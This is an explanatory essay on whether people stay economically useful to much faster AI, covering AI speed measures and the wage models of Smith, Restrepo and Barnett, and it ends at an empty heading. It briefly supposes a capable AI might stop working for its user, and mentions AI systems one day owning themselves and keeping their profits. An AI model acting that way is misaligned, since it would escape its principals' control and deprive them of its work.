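# Whether humans can remain economically useful to much faster AI systems

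## What "faster" and "economically useful" mean

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what economic role people would have if AI systems could do all or nearly all work many times faster than people can. Some expect wages to hold up because computing power would stay scarce. Others expect wages to fall below the cost of living, or expect people to live as owners and clients instead of workers. Part of the disagreement comes from the terms "faster" and "economically useful". A system can be faster than a person in several largely unrelated ways, and a person can be useful to an economy without having a job.

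Suppose a freelance analyst spends a forty-hour week on each market report she sells, then hires an AI system that produces the same report in an hour. The example is only partly invented. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for one of the leading models of November 2026, advertises reports "that could take a week of effort", though it does not state how long the model needs for one. The analyst now faces two questions: what she can still sell to customers who can hire the same system, and why the system would keep working for her if it becomes far faster and more capable than she is.

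### Speed, throughput and delay

The system may have finished the report in one hour because one running copy worked forty times as fast as the analyst, or because forty copies each did a fortieth of the job at her pace. *Serial speed* is how fast one running copy of an AI system completes a chain of dependent steps, compared with a person. *Throughput* is how much work all running copies complete per hour, and a company can raise it by running more copies without making any copy faster.

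On some jobs, a hundred copies at human speed take as long as one copy at 100 times human speed. If a firm has 1,000 invoices to check and each takes a person an hour, both finish in ten hours. The fast copy is quicker when each step depends on the one before. If finding a fault in a machine takes 1,000 steps that would each take a person an hour, and each test result determines what to test next, the fast copy still needs ten hours. The hundred copies need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, because only one of them can work at a time.

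Most jobs can be only partly divided. If a share *p* of the work divides freely among *N* copies at human speed, a job that takes one person *T* hours takes the copies *T* × [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*] hours. This is Amdahl's law. If nine tenths of a 1,000-hour job is divisible, a hundred copies need 100 + 9 = 109 hours. A million copies would still need slightly more than 100 hours.

AI companies already sell serial speed and throughput separately. For double the normal price, Anthropic runs Claude Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster, which increases serial speed. The company also reports that the model can coordinate hundreds of subordinate copies, or more than a thousand, which increases throughput. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays the company's account of an experiment in which over 1,000 of these subagents built a working prototype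 of an operating system in eight days. If all of them ran throughout, their combined running time was about 22 years, but we can't tell from that total how fast any single subagent worked.

Delay, the wait between a request and the start of the answer, is another separate quantity. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and *Comparison of Models*, by the AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes that reasoning in its "time to first answer token". (Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a language model reads and writes.) The firm's page on an OpenAI model, *GPT-6 Astra*, shows that delay can vary widely while generation speed barely changes. The model produced 45 to 49 tokens per second at all five of its effort settings, but the wait for the first word of the answer rose from 3 seconds at the lowest setting to 200 at the highest,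 and the time per benchmark task rose from 3.1 to 19.2 minutes, because the model wrote about five times as much.

Speed also depends on the length of the prompt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the delay before OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol began responding grew more than proportionally as prompts got longer.

### How fast current systems are

The leading models on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* generated roughly 80 to 100 tokens per second in late October 2026. Special hardware can make a capable model much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed.

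The best figures on human speed are for reading. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that people silently read English non-fiction at 238 words per minute and fiction at 260, and read aloud at 183. The journal article *A Lingering Question Addressed* puts silent reading at almost twice the rate of typical speech, and cites studies in which listeners still understood recordings well at 275 words per minute. Typing is slower than any of these, at perhaps one word per second for a quick typist, according to a comment under Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024).

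The table converts tokens to words at the rate used in that comment, 20 words for every 50 tokens. This rate is cautious, since a common rule of thumb for English, three words for every four tokens, would nearly double the figures for the models.

| | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Person typing quickly | – | about 60 |
| Person speaking | – | somewhat above 120 |
| Person reading non-fiction silently | – | 238 |
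| GPT-6 Astra (highest effort) | 79 | about 1,900 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 83 | about 2,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (highest effort) | 97 | about 2,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode | up to 750 | up to 18,000 |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | about 40,000 |

So a leading model writes eight to ten times as fast as a person reads, and over thirty times as fast as a person types. A model's speed can change. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 79 tokens per second in October and at 45 after its successor came out. The fastest model also tends not to be the best one. K2 Horizon 375B generated 681 tokens per second in the October table but scored 18 on the firm's intelligence index, where the leaders scored 57 to 59.

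The speeds in the table don't show how much more work a model gets done than a person. At 60 words per minute, the analyst could type a 10,000-word report in under three hours. She spends the rest of her week working out what to type, and much of a model's time also goes into working out its answer. In the October measurements, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort took 649 seconds to deliver a 500-token answer, including 644 seconds before the answer began.

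Time per task is therefore the better measure. The November edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard gives 41.5 minutes per task for Claude Fable 5.2 and 14.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra, counting only the time spent generating tokens. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI estimated about 40 minutes per task for GPT-6 Astra and about 75 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Time per task can fall even when tokens per second stay the same, because a model may need fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new Astra beat its predecessor on an internal test of professional work with 22% fewer output tokens. Without a human time for the same task, done to the same standard, we can't calculate how much faster the machine is, and the "forty times" in the analyst's case remains a supposition.

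### Clock rates and task lengths

Some people cite a much larger number, claiming that machines think ten million times faster than humans. They get it by dividing the clock rate of a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models, by the firing rate of a brain cell. The chip runs at about a billion cycles per second, and the cell fires at most about a hundred times per second.

Erdil explains why a language model produces words far more slowly than its chip ticks. On the Nvidia A100, a chip common at the time, fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if it uses the chip efficiently. A large language model has on the order of 100 layers with at least two such multiplications each, and they must run in sequence because each layer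 works on the previous layer's output. That makes 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, per token (a fragment of a word), which is about 50 tokens per second. The chip ticks some 20 million times for each token. A single nerve impulse is not a thought either, so the famous ratio of ticks to nerve impulses does not compare steps of reasoning.

Erdil's case against the clock rate holds up better than his estimate of what hardware could do. Ultrafast mode runs at fifteen times his figure of 50 tokens per second. He also concluded that the models of 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, because the brain's estimated computing capacity would be enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. But this compares raw capacity, which has little bearing on how long a person takes to work through a chain of steps.

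One reader of the post objected that whenever AI has been able to do a task, it has done it far faster than people. In reply, someone noted that 1997 chess programs running on ordinary computers needed orders of magnitude more thinking time to play at the level of the top players. Another commenter calculated that a machine with a dedicated circuit for every connection in the network could run about a million times faster than the brain, but would need about 310,000 times as much silicon for a model like GPT-3.5. Erdil's side replied that signals cannot cross so large a machine quickly enough, and the two sides did not resolve the disagreement.

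However, today's speeds are probably nowhere near a physical limit. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, lists ways to increase them, including smaller models trained to imitate larger ones and chips with a single model wired into them. The essay's guess is that a programming task that took 1,500 milliseconds on fast hardware could take about 10. Nobody has built such a system, but a serial speed of 100 times the human rate is a reasonable assumption, unlike the ten-million figure.

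METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model, since superseded, at a 50% success rate, and only 27 minutes at 80%. These times measure the difficulty of the tasks, not the model's speed, so the horizon would be the same whether the model finished a five-hour task in ten minutes or over a weekend.

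### Worker, client, owner

As a *worker*, the analyst sells her labour, and the AI system competes with her directly. As a *client* or *employer*, she decides what she wants and pays for it, which makes her useful to whoever supplies it. As an *owner*, she has assets, such as a flat, a patent or shares in a chip maker, and other people pay to use them whether or not she works. Most adults in rich countries combine these roles. An AI system that wrote better reports would hurt her as a worker but could help her in the other two roles, since reports would get cheaper and her shares might rise.

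People may "still have jobs" that do not pay a living wage, which covers the ordinary cost of living. A job may not even pay a *subsistence wage*, the lowest wage on which a person can stay alive. Nor does full-time work guarantee a good income, as a hospital cleaner may find. A good income also need not come from work, since a pensioner can get one from a large portfolio. Forecasts that seem contradictory are sometimes about different things, such as whether people will have jobs and whether they will have good incomes.

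Four terms from economics come up throughout the debate.

*Marginal product* is the extra output from one more unit of an input. Suppose a bakery makes 200 loaves a day with two bakers and 260 with three. The third baker's marginal product is 60 loaves a day. In a competitive market, the value of those 60 loaves, minus the flour and other costs, sets what the bakery will pay a baker.

*Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative given up when a resource is used for something else. A plumber who spends a Saturday painting her own fence pays for the paint and gives up the 400 dollars she could have earned on a call-out.

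The party that gives up the least other output to produce something has a *comparative advantage* in it, even if that party is worse at producing everything. In an hour, a lawyer can draft one contract or type twelve pages, while her assistant can draft a tenth of a contract or type six pages. For each page typed, the lawyer gives up a twelfth of a contract and the assistant gives up a sixtieth, so the assistant has the comparative advantage in typing, though the lawyer types twice as fast.

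A *principal* is a party that delegates a task, and an *agent* is the party that carries it out. A homeowner who hires a builder cannot see how much insulation went into a wall once it is plastered. The builder knows, and may prefer to save on materials. Because checking on him or replacing him is costly, he can sometimes earn more than the least he would have accepted. Economists call this surplus an *agency rent*.

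## The case that scarce computing power keeps human work worth paying for

Noah Smith, who writes the economics newsletter Noahpinion, accepts that AI systems may one day do every task better than people do. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024. He gives the example of a venture capitalist called Marc, who types almost inhumanly fast but still hires a secretary.

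Marc wouldn't need a secretary if he could copy himself for free. A company can start another copy of an AI model at any time, but each running copy needs *compute*, the computing capacity available per unit of time, including the chips and energy that supply it. The world has only so much compute at any given moment, and human brains and muscles use none of it. An essay from Econlib likewise contrasts people, who are limited by time, with AI, which is limited by compute.

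In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can carry out a one-hour medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. The same compute could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour, so using it as a doctor wastes $1,000. The AI system should therefore do the engineering, and the human doctor should see the patient.

The human doctor in this example can earn at most $200, because that is what her appointment is worth. An AI would need a fifth of the compute to do the same work, but that compute would earn $400 if used for engineering, so nobody has a reason to replace her.

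### The conditions Smith attaches

Smith said only that people might always have good jobs, though many readers took this as a promise. When he reposted the essay two years later, he stated at the top that this would require limits on the total amount of AI that do not also apply to people. He named two such limits, a shortage of compute and restrictions on the energy and land that data centres may use. In *What if everyone is wrong about what AI does?*, published between the original essay and the repost, he had also included limits on data and had called the whole argument a thought experiment.

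Energy complicates the argument because people need it too. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, the owners of AI could bid up energy prices until other people could not afford fuel or food. Smith compares this to horses, which were still good at pulling things when cars arrived but took up city land and human care that had become more valuable elsewhere. He thinks chips are a tighter limit than energy. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, while energy prices have hardly moved, so something other than energy must be making compute expensive. By August 2026 he was giving the danger more weight. In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, he describes competition for natural resources as the real point of his original essay and favours limiting AI's use of them in the long run.

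He also lists ways things could go badly even if the forecast comes true. Doctors and hairdressers might get a 10% raise while a few owners of AI infrastructure become quadrillionaires. The tasks in which people have the comparative advantage could change quickly. If AI took over medicine for ten years and the work then returned to people, medical schools would have declined. AI systems might also one day own themselves, and their profits would then no longer go to people.

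Technologists often replied that Smith didn't understand how cheap compute would get. He answers that his argument holds however much compute there is, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more AI, and so the opportunity cost of using AI on minor tasks keeps rising "without limit". He is right that as long as compute is finite, using it for one thing means forgoing another. But it doesn't follow that each *unit* of compute becomes more valuable, and in Smith's argument people's wages depend on the price per unit. For decades the world has spent more and more on computing while the price of a single calculation fell.

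### What happens when an AI hour gets cheaper

Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or process 50 clerical files in an hour of running time, while a person can produce 1 design or process 5 files in an hour. The AI system is a hundred times as productive as the person at designs and ten times as productive at files. But it gives up two designs for every file it processes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design, so she has the comparative advantage in files.

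When she processes five files, she frees a tenth of an hour of AI time, which is enough for ten designs. An employer will therefore pay her up to a tenth of the price of an AI hour for that work.

| Price of an AI hour | Price of a design | Price of a file | Most the person can earn per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $20 |
| $20 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $2 |

She works as well as before, but her pay fell from $20 an hour to $2 because the compute she saves got cheaper. An hour's pay buys ten designs or five files in both rows, so she would be no poorer if she spent everything on things that AI systems make. But her rent is unlikely to fall tenfold, since nobody can make more land, and the argument that wages drop below the cost of living starts from this problem.

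A tenth of the price of an AI hour is also the most a person can earn from an hour of filing. If people can process every file anyone wants and still have hours left over, they will compete with each other and drive the pay down. It can fall as far as what a person could earn by making designs. At one design an hour, that is $2 when an AI hour costs $200. The wage is therefore between $2 and $20. It reaches $20 only if there is so much filing that AI systems have to do some of it too, so people in this example earn the most when machines are doing the same job. That maximum would drop if the AI system got faster at processing files.

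### Restrepo's model of a whole economy

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, worked out what this logic implies when it applies to every kind of work at once. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, starts from one equation for each type of work:

X = L + Q/α

*X* is the quantity of work done, *L* is the human labour that goes into it, and *Q* is the compute that goes into it. *α* is the compute needed to do what one person does in one unit of time. In the example above, *α* is a tenth of an AI hour for files and a hundredth for designs. If *α* is infinite, no machine can do the work at all. The plus sign means that when *α* is finite, people and compute can completely replace each other within a type of work. A production function then combines all the types of work into the economy's output, *Y*. Restrepo lets that function take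 almost any form, as long as it has constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of every type of work gives twice the output.

He makes two assumptions about the future. The first is that the economy develops artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every type of work with some finite amount of compute. The amount may be enormous. AGI in this sense makes it possible to replace everyone, but not necessarily sensible. Restrepo includes physical work by counting the energy that machines need as part of *Q*. He includes therapy and nursing on the grounds that enough compute could make up for a missing human touch. As he puts it, few parents would keep a sick child from a vastly better machine doctor because it lacked one. (Some work may be worth paying for only because a person does it, which is a separate dispute.)

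The second assumption is that total compute is finite at every moment but grows without bound. He cites as precedent the growth of the world's computing capacity from 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007 and about 10²¹ now.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck work* must expand or become ever more valuable for the economy to keep growing. His likely examples include producing energy, feeding people, moving goods, advancing science and keeping order. *Supplementary work* can stay fixed in quantity and bounded in value while the economy grows. He suggests literature, hospitality, customer support, the courts and, perhaps, academic economics. He treats these lists as illustrations, since which work belongs in each group depends on what people in the future want.

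### Why machines end up doing all the bottleneck work

If only people produced energy and compute did everything else, the energy supply would stop growing at some point because the number of people is limited. As the rest of the economy grew, energy would become ever more valuable. Once algorithms stopped improving, adding compute would not raise the value of an extra unit of compute. Eventually an hour of energy work would be worth more than the compute needed to do it, however large *α* is, and someone would move compute into energy. The same holds for every bottleneck. It need not hold for supplementary work, such as a hotel receptionist's, because the value of that work has a limit and may never reach the cost of the compute.

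Restrepo argues that this is consistent with the textbook theory of trade, which says that countries gain by specialising in their comparative advantage but doesn't require both sides to specialise. If AI systems resemble a foreign country that trades with people, they can still make some files as well as designs. In the economist David Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. When one country is far larger than the other, it makes both goods and thereby sets their relative price.

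The clerical example works the same way. Suppose a thousand people process 5,000 files an hour, and every product needs both designs and files. As AI hours multiply, the number of designs could grow from thousands to billions, but the extra designs would be useless without more files. AI systems therefore make both, and a file is worth two designs because an AI system could make two designs in the time it takes to process one file. Comparative advantage still leads people to specialise in files, but it doesn't stop AI systems from processing them too.

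### Why people earn what their work saves in compute

Restrepo's wage result follows in a few steps. It is simplest if all work is bottleneck work:

1. Compute now does some of every type of work. A person who does one unit of work therefore saves *α* units of compute, which can go elsewhere.
2. So we can count people as if they were extra compute. The economy's total resources are *Q* plus the sum of *α* × *L* over all types of work, where *Q* now stands for all the compute in the economy.
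3. Because of constant returns, output is proportional to this total. The constant of proportionality, *A*, is the output that one more unit of compute adds.
4. People contribute the most by doing whichever task within their skills would cost a machine the most compute. Restrepo calls that amount the skill's compute-equivalent units, or CEU.

With *H* people of each skill, the result is:

Y = A × (Q + sum over all skills of CEU × H)

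In a competitive market, pay equals marginal product, so each person earns *A* × CEU. This *compute-equivalent wage* equals the cost of the compute that would do the same work. For the clerical worker, CEU is a tenth of an AI hour and *A* is the price of an AI hour, so the wage is $20 or $2, as before.

In the old economy, more compute made each worker more useful. If output was the square root of the product of compute and labour, for example, doubling compute would have raised a worker's marginal product by 41%. Restrepo's final equation instead adds compute and labour, so doubling compute increases output a great deal but leaves the worker's marginal product unchanged. The economy can therefore grow without limit while workers' pay levels off.

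People who do supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than the compute-equivalent wage. If they earned more, it would be cheaper to automate their work. Smith's doctor, for example, earns $200 for work that would take $400 of compute. Fortune's article on the chapter, *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026), led with the jobs that are not worth automating. Restrepo raises the possibility that much of today's work would survive in this way, but he does not prove that *most* of it would. It is also not obviously good for workers to keep jobs because those jobs pay too little to be worth automating.

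Restrepo's model also undercuts the most attractive part of Smith's forecast, the suggestion that people would happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment if average income reached $10 million a year. They could afford it, but in the model nobody pays a human doctor $2,000 when $50 worth of compute would do the same job. Patients' wealth raises the fee only if it also raises the price of compute.

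Wages can still rise if compute is also used for scientific research. Restrepo extends the model to include this research, which improves technology and so multiplies all output. He derives growth rates for output and technology but not for wages. If people still earn their marginal product, however, wages must grow at the same rate as technology. That rate is the growth rate of compute divided by *β*, a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grew by 10% a year and *β* were 2, technology and wages would grow by 5% a year and output by 15%. Workers would get richer, but their share of output would shrink.

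### How small the labour share could get

The *labour share* is the part of total income that is paid for work. In Restrepo's final economy, it can't exceed the human share of all compute, where each person counts as the amount of compute needed to replace them. To illustrate, he uses estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, which gives 8 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁷ for 8 billion people. (Elsewhere in the chapter he starts the range at 10¹⁵, which would cut the smaller total tenfold.) That is about 10⁵ to 10⁷ times the 10²¹ operations per second of all today's computers. If computers reached 10⁵⁴, an estimate he cites for the distant future, the human share would be close to zero.

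| World's compute (operations per second) | Highest possible labour share, low brain estimate | Highest possible labour share, high brain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ (Restrepo's figure for now) | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 10²⁶ | 44% | 99% |
| 10²⁸ | 0.8% | 44% |
| 10³⁰ | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 10⁵⁴ | about 10⁻²⁶ % | about 10⁻²⁴ % |

So the limit has no effect at present. It starts to take effect when the world's computers have about as much computing power as humanity, and a hundredfold increase from there reduces the labour share to around 1%.

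The figure of 10²¹ is already too low. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that Epoch AI had counted AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in AI work, so these chips alone provide about 1.5 × 10²² operations per second. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, it would match all human brains combined in about eight years on the low estimate and twelve on the high one.

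The model depends on the compute a machine would need for the most demanding task a person can do, and brain operations may be the wrong measure of that. A person doing long division uses her whole brain, but a pocket calculator can replace an hour of her work with almost no compute. Nobody has measured the compute needed for most occupations. If it is a thousandth of the low brain estimate, two years of tripling would be enough.

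If half the population stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but with compute at 10³⁰, output would drop by less than half a percent. Restrepo's chapter takes its title from this result. People would still earn wages, but most income would go to the owners of compute. Restrepo suggests sharing that income through a universal income or by treating compute as a public resource.

### Why average wages end up higher, and higher than what

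Restrepo nevertheless argues that AGI leaves workers better off on average than before. He imagines a small, representative group of workers who wall themselves off after AGI arrives and go back to the old ways of producing things. With constant returns, the group can run the old economy in miniature, so its members would produce the old average wage per head. The outside economy would lose what they had been adding to its output, which is the new average wage per head. A competitive economy already gets the most output from its resources, so walling people off can't raise total output. The new average wage must therefore be at least as high as the old one.

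The proof concerns the average across workers, so some may lose heavily while others gain. It also requires that compute and human skill be the only scarce resources, because otherwise the walled-off group would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges this and adds that AGI would help expand the supply of both.

A bigger difficulty is that the "old economy" in the proof contains no compute. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, their published comment on the chapter, point out that today's economy is already partly automated. Restrepo shows that full automation beats no automation, but it is less clear that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Thompson and colleagues note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

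We can adapt Restrepo's thought experiment to see how much this matters. Workers who wanted to recreate *today's* economy behind their wall would have to bring today's computers and rent them at the new price. Suppose that for every $65 of output, $60 now goes to workers and $5 to the owners of the compute they use. If compute has become cheaper by then, the workers pay less than $5 and keep at least $60. If AGI has made compute so useful that it rents for ten times as much, they pay $50 and are guaranteed only $15. So workers are sure to do better than they do today only if compute doesn't become more expensive.

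Restrepo describes two ways the transition could go. In one, the algorithms arrive early and firms have to wait for enough compute to use them. The value of a unit of compute then falls steadily, and total wages rise throughout. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and workers move gradually to the rest, with temporary dips in pay. In the other, compute is plentiful and firms adopt each algorithm as soon as it works. The value of compute can then jump up, and total wages can jump in either direction. Members of a profession may earn very high wages while only they can do something essential, but their pay drops abruptly when the last of their tasks becomes automatable.

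### What the model takes as given

Much of this argument depends on the assumption of constant returns, which makes output proportional to compute and allows a small group to reproduce the old economy. Thompson and colleagues doubt that it holds. Materials such as rare earths might run short however much compute there is, and each extra unit of compute would then add less output than the last. *A* would fall, and the compute-equivalent wage would fall with it.

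Restrepo's production function covers people's satisfaction as well as the making of goods. Doubling everything someone consumes doesn't double her satisfaction, and as people get richer they shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment. People do much of that work today, but the shift wouldn't raise the ceiling on their pay so long as machines could do the same work. Athletes may be an exception, because audiences want to watch people compete. Even with such exceptions, according to Thompson and colleagues, the economy could grow without limit, provided that machines can do enough of the other work.

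Finally, they object to the assumption that compute will keep growing. More compute costs money, and chips are improving more slowly than they used to. The yearly gain in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they are approaching the same physical limits. Better algorithms can make up for some of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023 they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. But if progress in both chips and algorithms slowed, more compute would require proportionally more spending. Automation might then stop paying for itself, and compute could level off. Maja Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues estimated in 2024 that people would remain cheaper for decades at some tasks that computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

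The tripling of compute in 2025 doesn't refute this, because much of the recent growth has come from building more data centres. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold a year, so each watt delivered about a third more computing each year. The chips in Epoch's worldwide count draw over 10 gigawatts, around twice New York City's average consumption. Matching humanity's brains on the low estimate would take about 5,000 times as many chips, which at today's efficiency would draw some 50 terawatts, more than twice the energy the world now uses from all sources. If efficiency kept improving by a third every year for eight years, they would still need about 5 terawatts, more than all the world's power stations generate on average today.

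## The case that human wages fall below the cost of living

In Restrepo's model, pay holds steady because everything the economy needs can grow along with compute. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett (2025) argues that some essential things can't. He defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical work and any new jobs that arise. Once it exists, companies can add AI workers as fast as they can build hardware. If all those workers need something that stays scarce, each one adds less output than the one before. People compete with them for the same work, so human wages fall too, and eventually full-time pay might not cover food.

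### A thousand times as many workers

The third baker in the earlier example added 60 loaves a day. A tenth baker with the same ovens might add five, and a hundredth would mostly get in the others' way. Economists call this diminishing returns. If all the bakers are equally good, the bakery won't pay any of them more than the last one adds.

Barnett applies the same reasoning to a whole economy, with a standard equation for its output, *Y*:

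Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ

*L* is labour, including both people and AI workers. *K* is physical capital, such as factories and roads. *W* is land, which stands for any *fixed factor*, an essential input that investment cannot increase. *A* is the level of technology, though Restrepo used the same letter for the value of a unit of compute. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. If only labour and capital double, output grows but does not double, which economists call decreasing returns to scale.

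The wage equals labour's marginal product, which is the derivative of *Y* with respect to *L*:

wage = a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ × Wᶜ = a × Y/L

Since *a* is less than 1, the exponent *a* − 1 is negative, and more labour lowers the wage unless something else grows too.

Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. In a competitive market, labour gets 60% of all income, roughly as it does today. If labour grows a thousandfold, the wage is multiplied by 1,000^(−0.4), or about 0.063. If capital also grows a thousandfold, the multiplier is 1,000^(−0.4 + 0.3), or about 0.5.

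| What grows | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| Labour 1,000 times | 63 times | 6% of its old level |
| Labour and capital 1,000 times | 500 times | 50% |
| Labour and capital 1,000 times, technology 2 times | 1,000 times | 100% |
| Labour, capital and land 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 100% |

In the second row, labour still gets 60% of income, but people are only a thousandth of the workforce. Together they earn 0.06% of an economy 500 times as large, so each person earns half as much as before.

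### Whether equipment keeps up

The 94% fall in the first row happens only if AI workers multiply much faster than the equipment they use. Barnett thinks this is possible because the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would take extensive planning and slow permitting. But he also calls this version of his argument "imprecise and potentially misleading", because AI workers could help build the railways and do research that improves technology.

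The difference greatly affects how soon wages could reach subsistence. Suppose a worker now earns fifty times the cost of staying alive, and that cost doesn't change. Her wage falls to subsistence after an 18,000-fold increase in labour if only labour grows, but after an increase of about 10¹⁷-fold if capital keeps pace. A collapse within a few decades is therefore much easier to explain by a shortage of equipment than by a shortage of land, at least with these exponents.

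The price of compute so far shows no sign that AI labour is flooding the market. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in June 2026 that an Nvidia H100 costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although newer chips are much better and the world has far more compute. He attributes this to the rising opportunity cost of compute as models get smarter, and Smith's argument relies on the same effect. But today's AI can't replace workers in every task, so the rental price is weak evidence of what would happen once it could.

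Wages might also rise for years before they fall. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines take over one task after another. At first this raises pay, because workers concentrate on the remaining tasks and have more machinery to support them. Suppose that for every human worker, the economy has enough machines to do the work of nine people, and that every task needs the same amount of work. People then stay scarcer than machines until machines can do 90% of the tasks. The premium for human work shrinks as machines approach that point. Beyond it, the remaining tasks can't occupy everyone, and a person earns only what a machine earns for the same work.

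In a 2024 simulation by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise, then fall, then stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek consider the initial rise robust. They are less confident about the low final level, because other versions of the model fit today's data equally well but produce different final wages.

### The period of innovation and the period after it

Barnett's long-run argument draws on the economy before the Industrial Revolution. When a population grew, more people had to farm the same land, each extra farmer added less food, and wages sank to subsistence. People invented better methods, but too slowly to keep wages up. Economists call such an economy Malthusian. Industrialisation ended it by making innovation faster than population growth. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek describes the same change as a shift from land to labour as the main limit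 on production. Labour would stop being scarce if machines could supply it.

Barnett expects AI to bring a period of rapid innovation, followed by a return to Malthusian conditions. In the first period, a larger population of AI workers includes more researchers, so technology improves faster and can offset the scarcity of land. In the second, the economy approaches the physical limits of technology. Wages then fall because technology stops improving while labour and capital keep growing.

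With the exponents above, wages stay level only if technology improves about a tenth as fast as labour and capital grow. If AI workers and equipment both tripled every year, as the world's AI compute did in 2025, technology would need to improve by about 12% a year. That is far faster than rich countries have managed so far, though they have not had millions of AI researchers, who might speed up progress.

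Barnett argues that innovation can't continue forever because productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument that growth must end, but we can't infer from it when. A century of growth at 1% would multiply productivity by only 2.7. For wages to fall below subsistence within a hundred years, AI would have to use up the possible inventions very quickly, or AI workers would have to multiply faster than technology improved.

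The reply that innovation can keep wages rising for a long time is therefore serious, and Barnett largely accepts it for the near future. He thinks we are still far from the physical limits, and he expects the optimistic view to hold for many years after companies have widely deployed AGI, though not indefinitely.

However, innovation may not raise wages even while it lasts. In Trammell and Korinek's model with a fixed amount of land, better technology makes machines more profitable, so investors build more of them until the land is so crowded that each machine earns only what it did before. A person who does the same work as a machine gets no lasting raise either. If natural resources receive 5% of income and technology makes everything 1% more productive each year, output eventually grows by 20% a year while wages don't grow at all. If technology improves only the machines, wages fall towards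 zero. In the long run, wages rise only if innovation improves workers' productivity more than that of machines.

### A wage floor set by the upkeep of machines

In a Malthusian economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long. Workers starve, labour becomes scarcer, and wages recover. AI workers can keep wages below what humans need to live on, because they can work at any wage that covers their energy and other upkeep. If a person can no longer afford to work at that wage, employers can run another machine instead.

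Barnett argues that an AI system's upkeep could cost far less than a person's. People get tired, forget things and lose concentration, so an AI system could produce more per unit of energy even if its hardware were no more efficient than a human body.

Wages could fall below the cost of living even if machines were no faster than people, because people need energy all week but are paid only for the hours they work. A human body uses about 100 watts day and night, or 16.8 kilowatt-hours a week. Suppose a machine also uses 100 watts and works at the same pace as a person. If competition pushes the price of an hour's work down to the cost of the machine's energy, a forty-hour week earns the worker the equivalent of 4 kilowatt-hours, less than a quarter of what the worker's body needs. If the machine does forty times as much work with the same energy, the worker earns the equivalent of a tenth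 of a kilowatt-hour a week.

Barnett argues that the resources that make up land could also support computers, so a large enough population of AI workers could bid up the price of land throughout the solar system until people couldn't afford to eat. In his equation, multiplying the amount of labour by a thousand divides the amount of land an hour's pay can rent by a thousand. Better technology doesn't help, because it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. The wage could therefore fall below subsistence after a much smaller increase than the 10¹⁷-fold one calculated above for a fixed cost of living.

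### Why comparative advantage doesn't protect wages

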